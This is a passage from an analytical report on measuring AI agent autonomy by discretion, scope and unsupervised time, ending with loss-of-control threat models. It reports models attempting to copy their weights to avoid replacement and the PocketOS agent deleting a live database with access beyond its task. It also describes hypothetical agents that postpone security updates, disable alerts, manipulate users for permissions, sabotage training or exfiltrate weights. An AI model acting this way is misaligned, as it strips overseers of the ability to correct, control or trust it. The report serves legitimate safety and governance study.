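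The same ambiguity affects the finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt more. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the increase in automatic approval may come from users changing their settings. The extra interruptions show that some of these users are watching, but they show little about whether users are watching during the roughly nine in ten turns without an interruption.

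Claude Code also stops itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Offering this choice reduces the agent's discretion, because the user makes the decision, and it also ends the agent's turn. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

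Anthropic classed the vast majority of actions on the public interface as low-risk. About 73% of actions appeared to have some human involvement, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67% of actions) than in the simplest work (87%). The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Anthropic found in its checks that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

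Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to make up only 0.8% of the sample, but that is still about 8,000 actions. The figure comes from judging each action alone. Suppose an agent opens a customer list, copies it to a file and uploads the file to a public website. Only the upload is irreversible, and an assessor who saw it without the earlier two actions might take it for an ordinary file transfer.

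Turn length is the study's closest measure of unsupervised time, but it can greatly understate that time as well as overstate it. If an agent makes a mistake during a 45-second turn on Monday and nobody notices until a customer complains on Friday, the unsupervised time is several days.

### Why 42 minutes and five hours can both be right

Anthropic compared its 99.9th percentile turn, about 42 minutes, with METR's original estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had raised to 320 in January. The agent seems to work alone for only about a seventh as long as it could.

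Speed might explain the whole difference. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would take about 41 minutes to finish a task that takes the person 289 minutes. Seven is only an illustration, because METR says just that agents are typically "several times faster", but it shows that the two numbers don't conflict.

Users also want a success rate higher than 50%. Someone who wanted the agent to succeed four times out of five would have to choose tasks about one-fifth as long, which would take a person a little under an hour. At the same speed, the agent would finish in about eight minutes. METR's agents also work without interruption, in tests where mistakes have no real consequences, whereas people using Claude Code can lose real files.

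Anthropic calls the gap between what models can handle and what users let them do a "deployment overhang". The comparison with METR is weak evidence for it. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which is better evidence because it suggests that users were giving more latitude to models they already had. That inference is still uncertain, because the product, its users and their projects all changed over the same months.

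### Scoring an agent from its code

An assessor without usage records can still learn from an agent's code what its developers have permitted. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues tested this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Three researchers searched each application's code for particular settings and used them to score five attributes, each at one of three levels. One setting determines whether the agent waits for a person's input always, only at a stopping point, or never.

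| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code | 8 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host machine | 7 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No set limit on interactions | 3 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 |
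| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 |

Actions and environment make up much of an agent's scope. Orchestration partly concerns discretion, since a fixed sequence leaves the agent fewer choices. The last two attributes affect unsupervised time. Scoring the attributes separately preserves differences that a single score would hide. For example, GPT-Academic, one of the ten applications, had the highest level for actions, environment and orchestration but always consulted its user.

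The method is cheap and safe because nobody has to run the agent. It would have worked well on Carlini's compiler project. A few lines of code there skipped the permission prompts and restarted the agents, and the container settings would have shown how little the agents could access.

This method would have worked less well on the PocketOS agent, because that agent's code would not have revealed that a token in an unrelated file gave access to the live database. Even on ordinary applications, the three researchers had trouble agreeing about what an agent could do. Their agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Developers often add their own tools or combine several frameworks, which makes it hard to see everything an agent can do from any one piece of code.

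Code also doesn't show whether people pay attention. An agent that keeps logs gets the same score whether an engineer reads them every ten minutes or once a week. The score stays the same if the developer replaces a weak model with a much stronger one, because the method examines the scaffold, not the model. Leaving out the model is reasonable when measuring granted autonomy, but it means the score cannot replace a capability test.

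A related method looks at the tools available to agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined more than 1,000 public servers that connect AI models to financial tools, and sorted them into five "autonomy levels" according to what the tools allowed a model to do. From December 2024 to July 2025, new servers increasingly allowed models to carry out actions such as trades and transfers, rather than only read and analyse data. These levels measure scope, because a server that can transfer money would be at a high level even if a person had to approve every payment. The institute relied on public listings and did not check whether the tools worked as their publishers claimed.

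### Tests of self-replication

Replication tests check whether a model could extend its own scope and unsupervised time by copying itself to other machines. The UK AI Security Institute's benchmark, RepliBench, splits replication into smaller tasks, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider.

In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at simplified versions of the early steps (obtaining money and computing power) but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep their access. The institute considered them unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in order, undetected.

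An average score can make replication look easier than it is. Suppose replication takes four steps and a model succeeds at each one 60% of the time, independently of the others. It completes all four only 13% of the time. If its success rates are instead 90%, 90%, 30% and 30%, the average is still 60%, but it completes all four just 7% of the time. But a model may only need to succeed once. At 7% per attempt, ten independent attempts would give it slightly better than even odds, if nobody noticed the failures.

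A more recent paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), tests the steps together, using agents that break into another computer and transfer their weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), prompts and scaffold to it. It cites an earlier experiment in which an agent using Qwen2.5-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, replicated in 70% of attempts when it had direct access to the target machine. A company's closed model would first have to get its weights past that company's security, which an agent using a downloadable model doesn't have to do.

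Evidence on autonomous replication is still thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) found two studies that met their criteria, with conflicting results. They rated the evidence "speculative", the weakest grade on their scale. The rating concerns the quality of the studies, not the probability of replication, and it covers models only up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues also note that responsible researchers may never be able to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities, because that would mean letting a model replicate on the open internet.

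All of these tests measure capability, so a high score doesn't show that a model would try to replicate. The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously, although other researchers have seen models try to copy their weights after learning they were about to be replaced. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), larger models within a family generally posed a higher replication risk, but capability alone did not determine the risk, because highly capable models from different developers behaved differently.

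A successful copy also doesn't show how much unsupervised time a model would gain. A cloud provider might shut down one copy within an hour over an unpaid bill, while another might run for months on a forgotten university server. Both would count as successful replication, but how long each ran would depend mostly on how well people monitor their machines.

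## Can discretion, scope and unsupervised time be combined into one level?

Combining discretion, scope and unsupervised time into one level requires deciding how to weight them, such as how many extra hours without supervision count as much as access to a live database. A system that exceeds another on all three measures is plainly more autonomous. But when each system is higher on at least one measure, their order depends on the weights, and reasonable weights can reverse it. Engineers have still used single scales since the 1970s, and critics have objected to them for almost as long.

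### Ladders with a single scale

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of automation in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. The scale's ten levels describe how a person and a computer share a decision.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
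| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

People still use this ladder. VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* recommends it for describing AI agents and predicts that most will fall below level 10.

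The levels don't all measure the same thing. From level 2 to level 4, the computer takes over more of the choice, so its discretion increases. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in whether the person finds out what happened, which affects unsupervised time. The levels don't account for scope, so level 6 could describe a heating system or a missile battery.

A higher level doesn't always leave the person with less control. Suppose a level 6 payment system gives a clerk three seconds to veto an irreversible transfer, while a level 7 system makes the transfer, informs the clerk at once and allows a day to cancel it. The clerk has far more control over the level 7 system.

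Sheridan later helped to split up the ladder. To guide decisions about which functions to automate and how far, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A bank's fraud software might gather and analyse data on every card payment by itself but leave a clerk to decide which cards to block. A factory robot might do the reverse, cutting metal automatically after an engineer has studied the part and chosen the cut, so neither system is more automated overall.

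The five user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* form a newer ladder. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with a single agent and a single request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

- At level 1, with the user as operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries.
- At level 2, with the user as collaborator, they divide up the work, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks.
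- At level 3, with the user as consultant, the agent plans and does the work. The user can pause it or request changes but cannot take over.
- At level 4, with the user as approver, the agent turns to the user only when it needs something like a password or a go-ahead on the report's format.
- At level 5, with the user as observer, the user can read the activity log and switch the agent off.

The agent has the same tools and environment at every level of the ladder, so its scope doesn't change. The ladder combines discretion with the user's chance to intervene. An agent with more discretion usually gives its user less chance to intervene, but a level 3 agent that consults its user once a day has more unsupervised time than a level 5 agent whose user reads the log every ten minutes and has a working off-switch.

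### Schemes with several axes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began holding workshops in 2003 to define autonomy for unmanned vehicles. Participants soon found that independence from people was not enough to define it. A washing machine runs a wash cycle without help, but people would not call it highly autonomous. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) therefore present three axes in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*: human independence, the complexity of the mission and the complexity of the environment. Human independence depends partly on the share of time a person has to interact with the machine, which is 66% to 95% near the bottom of the scale and almost zero at the top.

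Huang and colleagues considered merging the axes into a weighted average but thought a single number would probably be too simple. They also asked whether a designer should treat scores of (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) as equivalent because each adds up to 15, but left the question open. Within an axis, they were ready to use only weights of one for relevant measurements and zero for irrelevant ones.

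Two of the ALFUS axes give higher scores to machines that can cope with more difficulty, so a high score partly reflects capability. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the machine can handle. A search robot that can handle a collapsed building is safer in a car park than one that can barely handle the car park. It also has a higher ALFUS score, so anyone using the score to measure danger would rank the safer robot as more dangerous.

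*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) separates a machine's relationship to a human controller, its complexity and the function it performs. A mine and a toaster both use a simple mechanical switch, and both work without a person once activated. They differ only in function, so the difference in risk comes from their function. Scharre and Horowitz consider it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without specifying the function.

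Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four axes for AI agents. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, on a scale adapted from the driving levels. Efficacy is how much the agent can affect its environment, which is close to scope. The other two are the complexity of the goals it can pursue and the generality of its abilities. They rate four systems, each from 0 to 5:

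| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude with tools scores at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every axis, and the Waymo car scores higher than AlphaGo on every axis. The other three pairs of systems have no clear order. For example, the Waymo car beats ChatGPT-3.5 on three axes, but ChatGPT-3.5 is more general.

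Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add their four scores together, but one of them, efficacy, is itself a sum. It rises by one point for each step up in the size of the changes an agent can make or in the type of environment it works in, which can be simulated, affected only through people, or physical. An agent with complete control of a simulation therefore scores 3, the same as a robot that can make only small changes in the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that particular uses may need different weights, and that the score might also need to reflect speed, scale and reversibility.

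The three kinds of environment leave out an important case, in which an agent acts directly on a live computer system. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted a live database. The database was not a simulation, no person stood between the agent and the damage, and the agent handled no physical object. Many of the things AI agents do at work are like this.

### A worked example

Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order. System A ranks above system B if A scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. If each scores higher on something, the rule doesn't rank them. A single level has to rank them anyway, usually by a weighted sum:

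*L* = *w*<sub>D</sub>*D* + *w*<sub>S</sub>*S* + *w*<sub>T</sub>*T*

Here *D*, *S* and *T* are the scores for discretion, scope and unsupervised time, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Consider three systems:

- A driverless shuttle circles a fenced loop for 18 hours a day, and staff check it only at the end of the day. It has few choices to make, but it could injure a passenger or a maintenance worker.
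- A missile-defence battery in automatic mode chooses which incoming objects to fire at, and it can destroy any aircraft within range. Its crew has a link to air traffic controllers and could discover and stop a mistake within a minute.
- A coding agent works for 12 hours overnight on a test copy of a company's software. It chooses which faults to fix and how to fix them, but it cannot reach the live system.

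Unsupervised time scores one point for every two hours, up to ten. The scores for discretion and scope are rough judgements on the same ten-point scale.

| System | Discretion | Scope | Unsupervised time | Level with 60% weight on scope | Level with 20% weight on scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Missile-defence battery | 3 | 9 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Overnight coding agent | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

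A regulator who worries mainly about how much damage a system could do might put 60% of the weight on scope and 20% each on discretion and unsupervised time. That ranks the battery first, the shuttle second and the coding agent last. Another regulator who worries mainly about the absence of human direction might put 40% each on discretion and unsupervised time and 20% on scope, which reverses the order. The regulators agree on every score and neither has made a mistake, so better measurements wouldn't settle their disagreement.

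The combined level also depends on how each scale is drawn, so equal weights aren't neutral. Suppose the time scale treated every doubling as equally important, as METR does with the length of tasks, and ran from 0 for one second to 9 for the shuttle's 18 hours. The agent's 12 hours would then score about 8.7 instead of 6. With 60% of the weight on scope, the agent's level would rise from 4.0 to 4.5, above the shuttle's.

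Multiplying the scores would give the battery zero, even though it can shoot down an airliner within its minute. The method does have some appeal, because it would also give zero to a system that cannot affect anything outside its container, however long it ran.

### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, rejected autonomy levels altogether in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies of levels and concluded that the studies were not particularly helpful for design and were even counterproductive, because they drew attention to the computer rather than to how it works with its operator, and implied that a vehicle runs at one level for a whole mission.

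A system can be at several levels at once. A surveillance drone might fly its route by itself while one person steers the camera and another must approve any strike. The division of work can also change between takeoff, patrol and landing. The Defense Science Board proposed that designers instead decide function by function what the computer does and what people do, for each phase of a mission and each rank of user, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. It also proposed that they state the trade-offs of each choice. For example, software that performs best in expected conditions may fail badly in unexpected ones.

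The board thought the military made too little use of proven autonomous functions such as automatic takeoff and landing. It objected to levels of autonomy because they are a poor guide for engineers, but they may still help a regulator decide which systems need extra review. Four months later the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, which classifies systems by a single function and so avoids most of the board's objections.

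In response to the board's report, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argued in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that autonomy has at least two meanings. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. This is nearly the distinction between capability and granted autonomy. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness, because a failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers controlled them in detail.

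Bradshaw and colleagues call the rovers' situation under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, when people let a machine work freely in a situation it cannot handle. A scale that averaged self-sufficiency and self-directedness would give a 6 both to a machine with scores of 9 and 3 and to one with scores of 3 and 9. The first is underused, and the second is likely to have an accident. As with ALFUS, the danger depends on the difference between two numbers, which a weighted sum with positive weights cannot measure.

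They also object that it isn't always clear which of two actions belongs higher on the scale, and that a machine's autonomy depends on its surroundings. A home thermostat works without supervision in a house but would fail outdoors in an Antarctic winter. Both objections apply to regulation as much as to engineering. Their complaint that levels give designers too little guidance matters less to regulators, who don't have to build the machines.

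### The case for levels

Legal rules need thresholds, and the law already has one for cars. The European think tank interface argues that classifying AI agents by autonomy would be a useful first step toward legal categories and liability rules. It draws on the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once a vehicle is autonomous enough. Interface proposes that responsibility for an agent should likewise move to its developers as users lose control over it. *Levels of Autonomy: Liability in the age of AI Agents* (2024) also uses the Act as its case study and proposes a taxonomy for agents.

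Levels work well for liability because a court needs to know who was supposed to be in charge, and levels based on the user's role show this fairly directly. If an agent at Feng's level 2 books the wrong flight, its user was a collaborator who could have taken over, whereas a level 5 user could only have read a log or switched the agent off. The levels don't measure how much harm an agent could do, so the same level can cover an agent that books flights and one that runs a power station.

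Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue more broadly that without grades for each axis, regulators would apply identical standards to very different agents, burdening the harmless ones or neglecting the dangerous ones. An agent that automates a single task might need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one might need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. This argument supports grading each axis, such as autonomy or efficacy, but it doesn't require a single level for the whole system.

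Users need something they can understand at a glance, and few would read a profile with four scores. But many drivers misunderstand even the six-number scale used for cars. Feng's roles may work better because each one describes what the user has to do, like the categories Koopman proposed for drivers.

The strongest practical argument is Feng and colleagues' point that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy. A company can't easily make a model less capable after training it, but it can, within an afternoon, require the agent to ask before spending money. A regulator could therefore demand a lower level without forbidding the model.

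### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose using their levels of autonomy to certify agents. An autonomy certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. An outside body would issue it, perhaps a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own tests. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

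A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it, with a quicker procedure for minor changes. This requirement is sensible, and it means that the certificate comes with a description of scope, much as a manufacturer states a driving automation level together with its operational design domain.

The proposed test, which Feng and colleagues call an assisted evaluation, is weaker. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. If not, the testers add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it succeeds, and the amount of help it needed determines its level.

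This procedure could give a dangerous agent a reassuringly low level. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and an agent that never consults anyone gets 40% of its tasks right. It fails the first round, and the testers keep adding help until it passes, perhaps at level 2. In use, the agent would still run alone and get most of its tasks wrong, which is what Bradshaw and colleagues mean by over-trust. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but the certificate is meant to limit what it does without help. To support that limit, testers would have to check that the agent stops when it doesn't get approval.

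Feng's definition of a user creates another problem because the user can be another AI agent. A level 2 agent could collaborate closely with a second agent all night while every person in the company was asleep. The agent's certificate would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it whether a human was overseeing the work unless it also identified the user.

Users can also change an agent after its developer has obtained the certificate. Carlini's changes to Claude Code, for example, would have immediately raised its autonomy level. A certificate might still help if the software enforced it, perhaps by running only with its permission prompts enabled.

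### Levels in surveys of deployed agents

Researchers have begun to use these ladders to describe agents on the market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents (12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 products for automating business tasks). To qualify, an agent had to reach Feng's level 2, which Staufer and colleagues treat as equivalent to level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale.

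The two levels don't match very well. At Feng's level 2, the user and agent plan and carry out the work together. At Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3, the system does most tasks independently and needs a person only for critical decisions, which sounds more like Feng's level 3 or 4. Unfamiliarity with the ladder can't explain the mismatch, because Feng co-wrote both the ladder and the index. The scales divide the range in different places, so a regulation that required "intermediate autonomy" could cover different products depending on which scale its drafters had in mind.

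The index also depends on what companies disclose. Its researchers recorded autonomy levels, approval requirements and emergency stops from public documents, websites and demonstrations, without running experiments on the agents. For products that let customers build their own agents, they assessed the most capable version a customer could readily set up. The results therefore describe what the products are designed to permit, though customers may use them more cautiously. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety.

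Even so, the entry rules show how to set a threshold without converting different measures into a common unit. An agent had to pass four separate tests, for autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with its environment and generality. For example, it had to make at least three tool calls by itself and have write access to a computer. An agent that ran for a month but could only read files would not have qualified, however well it did on the other tests. A regulator could set separate limits for discretion, scope and unsupervised time in the same way. It would have to justify each limit, but would not have to decide how many unsupervised hours are equivalent to access to a database.

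## How does each of the three lead to loss of control?

Discretion contributes to loss of control by giving an AI system more chances to choose something its operators would not want. Scope affects how much damage such a choice can do and whether people can undo it. Unsupervised time affects how many of these choices build up before anyone corrects them.

### Discretion and incomplete instructions

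Economists and legal scholars have long studied how one person can get another to act on their behalf. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies their work to AI. An employment contract never specifies what to do in every situation, so the employee has to fill the gaps. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models. A complete contract would align a system's behaviour with its operators' objectives in every possible situation, but nobody can write one. Even if only 20 yes-or-no facts affected the right action, they could combine in more than a million ways.

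Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply the missing terms. A manager told to cut an office's costs knows not to sell the fire extinguishers, even though the orders don't mention them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* proposes research into AI that could fill gaps in the same way. Until AI systems do this reliably, their aims can depart from people's wherever people leave a choice open.

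Most departures are harmless, such as an odd file name. They become a problem for control when the agent can choose how to respond to people who intervene. Suppose an agent's job is to keep a website available, by whatever means it thinks best. The security team's updates each take the site offline for a minute, which counts against the agent's goal, so it postpones them without needing any hostility towards the team. An agent that could only restart the server could not have postponed the updates.

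### Scope and what people can undo

The damage from a poor choice depends on what the system can reach, as in the PocketOS deletion. Scope also affects whether people can undo the damage. An agent that wrongly decides a folder is obsolete may delete a copy, the original, or the original and its backups, and only the last deletion is permanent.

Whether an action can be reversed often depends on things outside the organisation that runs the system. A bank may be able to recall a payment within a day, but it can't undo the disclosure once a customer has read a confidential email. For loss of control, the most dangerous part of scope is access to the tools people use to correct the system, such as logs, backups, alarms and the settings that limit its permissions. A system that damages these makes every later mistake harder to find and repair.

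*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends limiting a system's permissions to the minimum the task requires. Operators can do this without predicting which bad choice the system will make.

### Unsupervised time and accumulated mistakes

Between reviews, an agent's mistakes can accumulate, and one mistake can cause others. A bookkeeping agent that puts a loan in the wrong account on Monday might use the false balance to approve spending on Tuesday and to file a tax return on Friday. By then an accountant has to correct the account, the spending decision and a tax return that has already been filed.

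Unsupervised time can matter even when a system does only one narrow task. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to a state pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic handles prescription refills. It warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years", and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Each refill might look reasonable by itself, since it repeats what a doctor once prescribed, but the harm comes from how long the prescription goes without anyone reconsidering it.

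### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how the three measures interact. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented:

*E* = *a* × *h* × *p* × *s*

Here *E* is the expected number of irreversible departures from what the operators want before a person reviews the work, *a* is the number of actions per hour, *h* is the unsupervised time in hours before that review, *p* is the chance that an action is a departure, and *s* is the share of departures that nobody can undo. More discretion tends to raise *p*, and more scope tends to raise *s*.

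Suppose one agent edits a test copy of a company's software for eight hours, and another handles payments and customer emails for half an hour.

| | Eight-hour agent | Half-hour agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 60 | 60 |
| Hours before review | 8 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an action is a departure | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected departures | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Share that nobody can undo | 0.01 | 0.5 |
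| Expected irreversible departures | 0.0048 | 0.015 |

The eight-hour software agent makes 16 times as many departures as the half-hour payments agent, but the payments agent carries about three times the risk of an irreversible one. The software agent would have to run for 25 hours to reach the same risk. The company could lower the payments agent's risk to the software agent's level by reviewing its work about every ten minutes, or by making more of its actions reversible, for example by holding each payment for an hour.

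Discretion can change the order again. If the company told the software agent to "improve the product" instead of fixing listed faults, and this raised its chance of a departure from 0.001 to 0.004, its expected irreversible departures would rise to 0.0192. Because the terms multiply, cutting any of them tenfold cuts the result tenfold, so an operator can start with whichever is easiest to cut.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

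A pilot that began in Utah on October 5, 2026 loosens supervision in stages while keeping scope narrow. Nolla Health uses an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne to adults. The system chooses from preapproved treatment pathways using facial images and structured clinical data, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It doesn't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne.

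ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's description of the three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Longest wait for a physician's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription | None, since approval comes first |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | About a week |
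| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | About a month for the sample, no limit for the rest |

ASCO AI in Oncology reported shorter intervals, with daily reviews in stage 2 and weekly samples in stage 3. In both accounts, the system's unsupervised time grows while its discretion and scope stay almost the same.

Stage 1 must last at least four weeks and stage 2 at least eight. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These tests are reasonable but cannot rule out rare harm. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.6% if there were 500 patients. Much of the protection comes from the narrow choice of treatments, because a wrong acne cream is unlikely to do lasting damage.

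The monthly sample in stage 3 is better at finding repeated errors than isolated ones. A single wrong prescription has a 10% chance of being sampled. If the system makes the same mistake with seven patients in a month, there is a 52% chance that the sample includes at least one of those prescriptions, although the physician must still recognise the mistake. Patient follow-ups are a second check. They happen weekly, and the system refers patients who aren't improving to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

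Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hopes to extend the programme to patients aged 13 and over, and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. A review schedule that is adequate for acne creams might be too loose for those uses. Nolla cannot extend the looser supervision to riskier treatments on its own, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) covers its services "solely as outlined in the Proposal" and requires all parties to agree in writing to any change to the proposal.

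### Where the model fails

The formula treats its terms as independent, but time also affects what people can undo. A company that keeps backups for seven days can reverse a deletion it discovers on day six but not on day eight. If doubling the eight-hour agent's run also doubled its irreversible share, its risk would be four times as high. The formula also gives every departure the same weight, whether it results in an embarrassing email or a ruined power station.

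A capable system might change the terms itself. It could find new credentials or persuade someone to grant them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* advises developers to plan for the possibility that highly capable systems will manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more permissions. A system could also delay detection. Suppose the eight-hour agent switches off an alert in one run out of 100, and nobody notices for 30 days. Even if it behaved no worse during that month, those rare runs would nearly double its average risk, from 0.0048 to 0.0091. An agent that deliberately hid its work would probably behave much worse.

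Copies of the same model may also fail together. If 1,000 eight-hour agents make independent mistakes, they produce about five irreversible departures per shift, and staff soon learn to expect them. If every copy instead responds to the same trigger in the same way, the average is still about five, but all 1,000 copies do something irreversible in roughly one shift out of 208, and nothing happens in the others. Such a group has a 62% chance of getting through its first 100 shifts without an incident, so a clean record over that period would be weak evidence that it is safe.

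The formula also gives a risk of zero when operators approve every step of a process that ends with them losing control. No single action departs from what they want, so *p* is zero throughout.

### Sabotage, escape and gradual handover

**Sabotage inside an AI company** is the threat Anthropic has described in most detail. According to the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a model might tamper with its successors' training, hide a weakness in code, or do poor work on safety research without saying so. It might do this because it pursues a dangerous goal, either persistently or only in certain situations. Anthropic also counts innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes work as part of this threat.

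Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people review what they produce. It considers sabotage highly plausible if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff "with very little human oversight", though the likelihood also depends on the models' goals and on monitoring. Anthropic rated the actual risk "very low but not negligible" in February and raised it to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

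Sabotage depends most on unsupervised time. A model that helps to build other models needs access to their code and data, which limits how far a company can narrow its scope. But there is usually a delay between the tampering and the harm. If a model corrupts training data three weeks before the training run begins, reviewers can prevent the damage by finding the problem within those three weeks. Poor work on safety research is harder to catch through review, because a reviewer may never know that a better result was possible.

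**Escape from operators** happens when a model copies its weights to computers outside the company, or sets up an unauthorised copy of itself on the company's own machines. Once a copy is running elsewhere, the company may be unable to switch it off. Escape depends most on scope. A model that cannot reach its weights or an outside connection cannot copy itself out, however long it runs. Limits on scope can also slow copying. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the company restricts outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying them takes more than 11 days, during which someone may notice.

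The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats. It also distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, such as sealed test environments and protection of the weights. Monitoring after the fact can limit reversible sabotage, but it may come too late to stop an escape.

**Gradual handover** can lead to loss of control without any tampering or escape. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control in terms of setting goals and achieving them, and argues that people can lose it gradually through AI far less capable than a superintelligence. It also distinguishes levels of control, so people can lose a less important level and still keep those above it. A delivery firm might let software choose its drivers' routes while its managers still decide which towns to serve. Later it might let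 the software choose the towns, and then set the budget. The managers would still have the authority to reverse any of these decisions, but after a few years no one at the firm may know how to plan without the software.

This threat depends most on discretion, because people hand over choices about ends as well as means. It can happen even if the software can access only a spreadsheet and managers approve its plans every morning. Competition encourages this handover. Bengio and colleagues expect economic incentives, strategic pressure and the hope of a lasting advantage from early adoption to influence how organisations deploy AI, including in critical infrastructure and AI research.

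### If a framework could use only one

Unsupervised time is closest to the meaning of loss of control, since people have lost control once they can no longer intervene in time. It also applies to failures nobody predicted, because a person checking the work may spot a problem that no rule describes. But frequent checks are little help if the first bad action is irreversible, as the nine-second PocketOS deletion would have been without the cloud host's recovery. Operators also tend to learn the true unsupervised time only after a failure, when they find out how long it went unnoticed.

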